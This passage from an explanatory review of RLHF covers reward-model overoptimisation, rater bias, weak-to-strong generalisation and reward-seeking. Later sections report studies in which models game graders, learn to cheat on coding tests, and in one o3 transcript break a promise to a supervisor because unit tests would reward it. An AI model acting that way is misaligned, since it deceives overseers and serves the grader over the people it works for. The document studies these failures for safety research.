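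The example has so far assumed that deference does no harm in itself. Suppose instead that a letter's value to the tenant falls by 0.3 times the square of its distance from the average level of deference, and that the score doesn't include this loss. The tenant's average gain over a letter picked at random is then 0.83 when n is 10, 0.95 when n is 100, and 0.85 when n is 1,000. Slightly too much deference does little harm, but strong selection produces letters that are far too deferential, and eventually the added harm outweighs any further improvement in their other qualities.

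### Heavy-tailed errors

The constant 29% also depends on the normal distribution, under which huge errors are extraordinarily rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, they are much more common. If errors have heavy tails and true quality doesn't, an answer with an enormous score probably owes it to one enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that as the score required for selection rises, the true quality of the selected answers then falls back to that of an unselected answer. The share of the gain lost approaches 100%. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.)

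The drift penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so the starting model makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that makes errors that large in 1% of its answers raises its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. A policy that made errors above a million once in 100,000 answers would gain as much with a divergence of about 0.0003. If errors were normally distributed, the first policy would need a divergence of about 5,000, which any ordinary penalty would prevent.

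Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and neither appeared to have heavy tails. The scores of realistic answers were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for text with exceptionally high scores. Using the best example they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, but the researchers measured scores rather than errors, and no search can cover every possible answer.

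Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, true quality can keep rising without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still mislead. If mediocre answers have large errors and excellent ones have none, strong selection will favour mediocre answers that happen to score far too high. Errors in rating the deferential letters depend on quality in a different way, because the trait that the raters overvalue does harm in large amounts.

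### What researchers have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human labels would have been expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true quality and used its choices as labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies for the smaller models' scores.

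The true score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimised went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results, the true score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true score began to fall only after more optimisation.

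Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one began with a higher true score and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its reward-model score and its true score was nearly the same. The more capable policy did not exploit the reward model's errors more in this experiment, which is some evidence that the strength of optimisation matters more than the policy's capability, but the comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues warned that the trend might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

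The rise and fall also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that some crude errors may matter less in larger ones.

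These experiments are only indirect evidence about rater disagreement and pool bias. In Gao and colleagues' study, one judge supplied all the labels, and they were consistent. The decline came from the smaller reward models' mistakes in imitating that judge. The study counted any bias the judge had inherited from OpenAI's forty contractors as true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture a further source of error, the gap between labels and what people want.

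Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested what happens when the labels themselves contain mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of people, and they trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest true score that each smaller model could achieve. Their theory predicts that this gain grows roughly in proportion to

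√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The formula closely resembles the best-of-n calculation, because the expected largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n). It also implies steeply diminishing returns. If K isn't the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the gain by only about 1.4.

In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% of them differed from the judge's true preference. The square-root-logarithmic trend still held for the two smaller reward models, where it explained about 95–96% of the variation between training runs, compared with 99% for clean labels, although a plain logarithm fitted the noisy results about as well. A third of the labels can therefore be wrong at random without changing the basic relationship between data and quality.

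The result doesn't extend to systematic errors. The altered labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of the changes probably affected close comparisons, where mistakes matter least. The changes also didn't favour one style of answer. If the same number of changes had all favoured longer answers, a larger dataset would have taught the reward model that bias more precisely. The judge's preferences again defined true quality, so any bias the judge shared with the labels would not have shown up as a loss.

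### Whether developers can hold back

A developer can stop optimising before quality falls. Gao and colleagues could see when to stop in their experiment because they had a measure of true quality. A developer who relies on the same raters to judge progress has no such measure. In the example of the tenants' letters, raters who like deference would keep approving of the results as n rose from 100 to 1,000, while the tenants became worse off. Early stopping works much better against errors that an independent test can reveal. Xiao and colleagues add that it can reduce preference collapse but not remove it, because the policy is still moving towards a distorted target.

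A stronger drift penalty has similar limits. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. It can also reduce capability. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical training, a much larger penalty delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. That training didn't use human feedback, but it shows why a developer seeking a more capable model might prefer a weak penalty. The weak penalty would then both increase capability and amplify the flaw, even if neither effect caused the other.

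A loss of variety can itself reduce capability, which creates some pressure to prevent it. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve. If 60% of preferred solutions use another approach, a policy that has collapsed onto that approach may fail on every attempt. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one to preserve variety and one to keep the policy close to the starting model. In theory, weighting the two parts correctly reproduces the raters' proportions, adjusted for the starting model's leanings. In practice, a compromise gave the best results because quality fell when the policy became too varied.

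Xiao and colleagues designed a penalty that in theory makes a model match the reward model's proportions exactly, but the simplest version made a small model write unnatural text. A modified version reduced the mismatch by 29–41% compared with standard RLHF. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proved that exact matching is impossible for a broad family of methods related to Nash learning if they convert preferences into payoffs smoothly. Even an exact match would reproduce the rater pool's proportions, which helps users only if the pool resembles them.

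Fresh labels are the best remedy for errors that appear when a policy starts writing unfamiliar kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total drift into k rounds with new labels for each should raise the true score by b × d × ln k. But new rounds don't recover the gain lost to independent errors, such as the 29% in the best-of-n example. More data also justifies only slightly more optimisation. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, ten times as many comparisons raise the permitted divergence by about 2.3.

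Fresh labels from the same biased pool could increase the harm, because a developer with more data has a reason to optimise more strongly, which would favour the pool's preferences further. Correcting the known error in the score is more targeted. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. To use it, a developer must already know that the raters reward agreement and be able to recognise when an answer endorses a false belief.

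## Whether more capable models see through flawed labels

A capable model might not need its developer to identify the raters' mistakes. If, as Wentworth suggested, pretraining has already taught it what people value, the labels only have to indicate which of its possible behaviors the developer wants, and a fair number of mistakes might not matter. Yudkowsky objected that a better learner will also learn the raters' systematic errors.

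Both arguments rest on the premise that a more capable model has learned more about the task and about the raters. They differ on which kind of knowledge training will bring out when the two conflict. Researchers can test this with existing models.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human raters with a small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than they are, and the closest experiment they could run was to have a small model supervise a large one.

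They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where the student ends up between the other two:

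PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose a small model picks the more useful of two letters to a landlord 60% of the time, and a large model trained on correct answers does so 90% of the time. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels instead, the PGR is 50%. The PGR would be zero if the large model reproduced the small model's choices exactly, mistakes included, and 100% if it still reached 90%.

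The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense and sentiment, students nearly always beat their teachers. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Larger students also recovered more of the gap, as the hopeful argument predicts, but on chess puzzles they recovered less than smaller students with the same teacher.

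Students did worst on the task closest to RLHF, which used the comparisons OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models on. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the letter example, recovering 10% would mean a score of 63%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They left open why preference data was so much harder, but one of their experiments offers a clue. Before training the students on the labels, they trained them to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without indicating which answers people had preferred, and recovery rose by roughly 10–20 points. Perhaps the students had learned less about this task to begin with, or the labels were less effective at drawing out what they had learned. Passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models, which helped in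 chess, made no difference here.

These figures need care when applied to rater-pool bias, because the "correct" labels in the ChatGPT task were the choices of human raters. A student with a PGR of 100% would have learned the raters' preferences as well as if it had been trained on them directly, despite the small model's mistakes. Learning any bias in the pool would therefore have counted as success.

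### Which mistakes the student copies

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues called this surprising, because they had trained every student to match the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. This result counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which a better learner copies its labels more closely, including the mistakes.

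The students still copied some mistakes, and copied more as training went on. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy on the ChatGPT data often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points to PGR on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying that point requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited labels, a student that fits them perfectly has a PGR of zero. Some of the students' improvement over their teachers therefore came from brief training on limited data.

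They had more success with a method that rewards the student for being confident in its predictions, even when these contradict the labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, median recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. When the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher, the method did little or made results worse. The method relies on the student's predictions being right where they conflict with the labels. That is a reasonable assumption for science questions, but less so for political ones, since larger models may have a political bias of their own.

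The experiments may also overstate how well the student avoids copying its teacher's mistakes, because pretraining does not prepare a large model to imitate a small one. A model trained on human writing has, however, had a lot of practice predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the teacher's mistakes are easy to imitate (Appendix E).

The first test used science questions that a language model had converted into long lists of numerical features. The student was a simple classifier that used all the features, while each teacher used only some, so the student could reproduce any rule the teacher followed. The student was little more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers made the mistakes random but kept the labels' accuracy the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random mistakes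 to the labels of a teacher the student could imitate. The student averaged out the random mistakes but kept the teacher's own, so it ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the random mistakes were added. This version probably best resembles real raters, who occasionally misclick but also share habits.

For several language tasks, the researchers also reversed the same number of correct labels in different ways. Results varied widely even though every set was equally accurate. When the wrong labels all belonged to the longest questions, students soon learned the pattern, which hurt their accuracy. With random reversals, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

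The last test made the teacher trivial to imitate by ending every question with a sentence giving the teacher's opinion. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% under ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method. So the student's knowledge of the task gave little protection against the teacher's errors once the teacher's answer was easier to predict than the right one.

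The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes may therefore not carry over to human raters. Burns and colleagues themselves expect future models to be very good at predicting people. A more capable model understands both the task and the raters better, and the paper's main experiments mostly measured the benefit of understanding the task.

### Random noise and model size

Random mistakes are a much easier problem. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs, with rewards based on whether the programs passed a set of tests. To corrupt the rewards in their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. If this happens with probability p, the average push from a group's test results is 1 − 2p times its normal size, but still in the right direction if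 p is below a half.

| Chance of reversal | Share of the signal left | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 |

The scores are for an 8-billion-parameter model, and a score of 1 means passing every test. There were only a few training runs, so the true loss at 20% could be anything up to about 3 points. The result at 50% varied enormously between runs.

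Plesner and colleagues also compared this model with a version half its size. At 40% noise, the smaller model at first had the higher best score, 0.804 against 0.769, but further runs of the larger model raised its average to about 0.817 and reversed the order. They concluded that the results don't support calling either size more robust. The test is narrow because the sizes differ only twofold, and the rewards came from running code rather than from people's preferences.

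Larger reward models may be less affected by flawed labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. It took more swapped labels to halve the larger model's gap between scores for preferred and rejected answers. But the two models also had different designs, so size may not be the reason. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a quality check could easily miss. When half were swapped, the labels contained no information, but the scores ranked answers by length instead of becoming random.

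Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found similar tolerance in an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on seven-level ratings of how much better one answer was than another. Replacing a quarter of the ratings with random ones left the model's performance about the same, and it still learned something useful when half were random. They ran this test on only one model size.

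Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels a developer needs. For a close comparison, if raters reverse their labels at a rate of p, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Aouad and colleagues also suspect that their noisy data needed more comparisons before the mistakes averaged out. A more capable model has little to improve on here because averaging already removes most of the effect of random mistakes, and there is no good evidence that larger models need fewer labels for this.

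Systematic mistakes can be far more damaging than random ones. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the real tests with a 30-billion-parameter judge model that predicted the results, the trained model's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was only 0.704, and later in training the judge's rewards kept rising while performance on the real tests fell. They did only one training run with each judge, and the weaker judge also made more mistakes, so the pattern of its mistakes can't account for the whole drop.

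Mistakes that follow a pattern can also be less harmful than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used models as raters in Cart Pole, a simple task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The smallest rater gave the wrong preference 45.8% of the time, yet the system it trained did well. With random mistakes at the same rate, training failed completely. Presumably the rater made most of its mistakes on attempts of nearly equal quality and was right about the ones that mattered. Afsharrad and colleagues similarly found that shifting every rating by one level did almost no harm, because their method learns where each level begins. Mistakes are dangerous when raters consistently prefer the wrong kind of answer, for example because they like deferential letters.

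### Attempts to correct the labels

A student model that could identify the reliable labels could ignore the rest. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a teacher model's internal activity as it produced an answer, whether that answer was correct. They then trained students only on the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct.

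On general-knowledge questions, one teacher scored 43.1%. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on an unfiltered sample of the teacher's answers, and 80.9% after training on the filtered, trusted answers. Training on correct answers would have brought it to 81.2%, only 0.3 points higher.

The same results show how PGR can mislead. If recovery is measured from the teacher's 43.1%, the student had recovered 81% of the gap before training. Training on unfiltered labels raised this to only 83%, while filtered labels raised it to 99%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 12% for unfiltered labels and 96% for filtered ones. When a student already answers most questions correctly, a high PGR is weak evidence that it learned anything from the labels.

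Their method would be hard to apply to human raters. The network learned to recognize a reliable answer by training on other questions with known answers, and it worked less well when the type of task changed. Developers have no answer key for how warm a wedding refusal should be, and they can't read a rater's internal activity as they can a model's. They could still use the method where an independent check exists, for example by asking whether tenants who sent a particular kind of letter got their deposits back.

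*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

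One of the agents' methods comes close to inferring intent in a literal sense. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example and combines each label with the student's own opinion using Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time on examples like this one and prefers letter A, while the student gives B an 80% chance of being better. The odds for A are then

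(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.58

or a probability of about 37%, so the method overrules the label. If the student had given B only 55%, the probability of A would have been 66%, and the label would have stood. The method can correct a label only when the student has a fairly firm opinion.

That requirement was a problem at full scale. The method had a PGR of 0.78 with the small models. When Wen and colleagues tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved the results by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's preferences on the production comparisons were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked only for a one-letter choice, with no reasoning. A better way of asking might work, but the method hasn't yet succeeded on a production system.

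Unlike developers, the agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time, so correct labels guided their search even though the agents never saw those labels. Their ideas also didn't always transfer to other subjects. Wen and colleagues tried two of them elsewhere, and both worked in mathematics but only one worked in programming.

Unbalanced data can limit what a student gains, no matter how many labels it has. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied tasks in which most examples contain a misleading clue. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may learn to judge the animal partly by its background. A teacher that does this makes mistakes on the minority of photographs with an unusual background.

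Their theory compares the minority's share of the correctly labelled examples the teacher learned from with its share of the new examples the teacher labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, a student with enough labels always ends up better than its teacher. If they differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. So a teacher that learned from photographs of which 10% were unusual can improve a student more when 10% of the student's photographs are unusual than when half are. The proof covers a simplified form of regression, but experiments on image classification showed the same pattern. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped considerably, and did not require knowing which examples belonged to the minority.

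Suppose a developer learns that its assistant serves poorer tenants badly, and responds by sending the same raters many more of those tenants' letters. The raters rely on rules of thumb they formed with little exposure to such cases. By analogy, Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a strong model might then improve less on the raters' judgment, even though the extra letters were meant to help. Using raters who know these cases first-hand would address the underlying problem, which is the current raters' inexperience.

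### Telling a value from an error

All these corrections depend on some idea of what the right label would have been. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why the labels alone provide little information about that. Each label is the sum of a target, which the developer wants the student to learn, and an error. If we add some amount to the target and subtract the same amount from the error, every label stays the same. Labels that favour deferential letters may come from raters who overvalue deference, or from accurate raters serving tenants who like it.

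In one of their examples, two teachers give the same labels in two possible worlds. A student trained on the first teacher's labels has a mean squared error 1 higher than the teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world is the real one. Comparing the teachers can't either, because their disagreements depend only on how their errors differ, so an error they share stays hidden. A developer who checks raters against one another will therefore miss any bias the whole pool shares.

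Li and Cai also show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In another of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This suggests that greater capability could backfire, because a more capable student can represent subtler patterns, including raters' subtler errors, and so may filter out less. But it can also represent the truth better, and which effect is larger will depend on the task. The proofs cover linear learners with squared error, a setting very different from training a large language model.

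The missing information may take little data to obtain. To choose how much weight to give five teachers, a developer has to estimate at most four unknown quantities from correct labels, however complex the student is. In RLHF, a correct label would be a judgment from the people affected, or evidence of how things turned out for them. A fairly small sample of tenants might therefore correct a bias that a huge number of further labels from the old pool would not remove.

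Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved a more general result in 2018, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two things: what the person values, and a "planner", which is the way the person turns values into choices. Suppose a rater always chooses the deferential letter. Several pairs of values and planners explain this equally well:

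| What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Deference | Picks the letter they value more |
| Firmness | Always picks the letter they value less |
| Getting the deposit back | Wrongly believes that landlords reward deference |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any set of values can fit any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, which is a way of turning values into choices. Watching the rater make a million more choices wouldn't reveal the rater's values, since every such pairing would predict the same choices. Their proof makes precise the difficulty Christiano raised about a perfect predictor of people.

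Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that the simplest explanation of a rater's choices is not reliably the right one. One of the simplest explanations is that the rater is perfectly rational and values whatever they choose. The true explanation has to describe both the rater's values and their particular biases, so it will usually be more complicated. Preferring the simpler explanation would then mean counting the rater's mistakes as part of what they want.

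The usual reply is that nobody interprets people from behaviour alone. We assume that tenants want their money back, that tired people make mistakes, and that someone who regrets a choice probably chose wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this, but argue that such assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed choices. A language model has read many passages in which people explain their choices, apologise for them or regret them, so it may have absorbed most of the assumptions it needs. It would be unlikely to conclude that the raters of Anthropic's early assistant wanted broken web links.

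But the reply is about what a model knows, and training can still reward something else. As with the Pell Grant labels, background knowledge matters less when there are many labels on the same question. If thousands of them favour deference, a model matches them best by predicting deference, much as students matched their teacher best by repeating its opinion when every question contained it.

Whether a more capable model sees through a systematic error in the labels therefore depends on the error. It is more likely to discount a mistake that conflicts with the rest of what it has learned, provided that training is brief or the method lets it disagree with the labels. It is also better able to copy a mistake that is easy to predict and looks like a sincere preference. A shared fondness for deferential letters is of the second kind, and so is most pool bias, because the raters aren't making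 a mistake by their own standards.

### Whose intent, when raters disagree

In the weak-to-strong experiments, every example has one correct label. Burns and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of how to combine different people's values, because they assume developers can avoid catastrophe without answering it. They may be right about catastrophe, but rater disagreement raises that question.

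In the wedding example, three in four raters preferred the long refusal and the rest found it cloying. A model that tried to infer the intent behind these labels would have several candidates, because the majority and the minority meant different things, and the developer may have wanted either the majority's taste or a message that suits the particular user. If raters serve as extensions of the designers' judgment, in Coyne's terms, the designers' intent decides which candidate is right. If they serve as a sample of the public, the labels were meant to convey the split itself.

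Methods that correct labels can erase such a split. Suppose a student assigns a 90% probability to the long refusal being better, and treats raters as right 75% of the time. When a rater from the minority chooses the short one, Bayes' rule gives that choice only a 25% chance of being correct, so the method reverses it. Another method that Wen and colleagues' agents found keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's view of the data, partly by checking whether similar examples have the same label. This makes sense if unusual labels are mistakes, but if they are the sincere choices of a minority, the method removes that minority's views from the data.

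A model could instead learn to predict how raters split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well language models predict both the majority label and the spread of human labels. Model size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting the spread. Reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers made predictions of disagreement worse, which is plausible because such training rewards a model for settling on a single answer.

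In the Pell Grant case, predicting the majority does little for the students who lose out, because they are the minority. If a model improves faster at predicting the majority than at recognising exceptions, its average performance could keep rising while it still fails the same people.

More capable models may also find more answers that everyone can accept. Where no such answer exists, the developer must still decide whose preference gives way, even with a range of scores or a perfect forecast of how raters will split.

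## Whether a model that knows the intent acts on it

Suppose a model has worked out that tenants need firm letters and that its raters like deferential ones. The labels still reward deference, so knowing what tenants need won't by itself make the model's letters firm. The argument that deviation falls holds only if the model acts on the intent even when its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards something else.

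Greater capability may make this harder. Suppose raters choose the worse letter in 10% of pairs. A model that always picks the letter that serves the tenant matches the raters 90% of the time. If a weak model tries to predict the raters' choices, but recognises only a fifth of their mistakes and wrongly expects a mistake in 5% of the other pairs, it matches them 87.5% of the time, which is worse than if it had ignored their mistakes. A strong model that recognises nine tenths of the mistakes, and wrongly expects one in only 1% of the other pairs, matches them 98.1% of the time. Understanding people better helps a model serve tenants, but it also lets the model score higher by predicting the raters' mistakes than by ignoring them.

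### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows the intent and a model that follows the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what models believe about the grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking, because good habits may be enough to earn them.

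The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the grader's preference as fact. Some of the documents described an OpenAI code grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. Others described users who preferred ordinary loops. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

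An earlier design that described only one party's preference had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The final design therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences, and trains a second copy of the model on the reverse claims. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define the result for a feature f, such as comprehensions:

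grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always obeys the grader, −100 for one that always obeys the other party, and zero for one that ignores both.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They paired the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law in all six possible ways. For each version, they trained 36 copies, one for every combination of the six pairings, two directions and three choices of coding style, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

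On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

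A preference for one kind of loop is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Grader gap |
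|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one, even though the documents claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished. Its behaviour could therefore look excellent under a good grader. The gaps are more informative than the absolute rates, because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading them, whichever belief it held. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

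In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests and that these would fail if it kept its promise, so it made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, but it is a clear case of a model that knew the intent and acted instead on how it expected to be graded.

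To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that copy. This is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, but the check remains incomplete.

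They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a setting where they learned to cheat on coding tests. Learning to cheat raised the average grader gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

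The study shows that more training can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people whose wishes the grader is supposed to represent. However, all the evidence of growth over training comes from one run of one model family, and OpenAI did not release these versions. Most measurements concern coding style on short tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code checker, not a human rater or a reward model. The study therefore doesn't show a model exploiting raters' fondness for deference.

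### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Redwood Research has proposed that reinforcement learning selects patterns of thought through the behaviour they cause. In the simplest version, if a share p of a model's attempts involve some habit, one step of training changes that share by about

step size × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy. With the same reward advantage, a habit present in 1% of attempts grows about 25 times more slowly than one present in half of them, so it can stay rare for a long time before spreading quickly.

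A trait can spread during training even if it isn't rewarded itself, because it accompanies something that is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how traits spread, on a small artificial policy. Rewards depended on a hidden quality of each action, and traits that merely tended to accompany that quality became more common. If raters reward warm letters, and warm letters are usually deferential, training could make letters more deferential even though no rater likes deference.

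According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), similar equations could predict whether a misbehaviour in a language model would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The predictions needed only measurements from before training and one constant fitted to a single run. The same misbehaviour could grow or shrink depending on what the developers rewarded, so further training did not automatically increase it.

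Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring these pressures. One such pressure may come from a habit being useful across many tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well across many kinds of task. Varied training could strengthen the effect. If a model practises on 1,000 tasks of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, each such trick gets ten rounds, but the habit of tracking the grader's preferences can still get all 1,000.

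Asking what the user wants is just as general a strategy, though. If the grader rewards the intended answer in 990 of the 1,000 tasks, following the user and following the grader earn the same reward in those 990. Following the grader earns more in the other ten. Such cases arise when raters make consistent mistakes or have tastes that users don't share. Correcting the rewards on those ten tasks would remove the advantage, but it wouldn't penalise a model that had already learned to follow the grader, because both strategies would then score equally well.

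Christiano is now much more pessimistic than this arithmetic alone justifies. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

Recent tests of released models are more encouraging. The security company Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several other developers' models had rates above 10%. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores also improve with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower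 is better).

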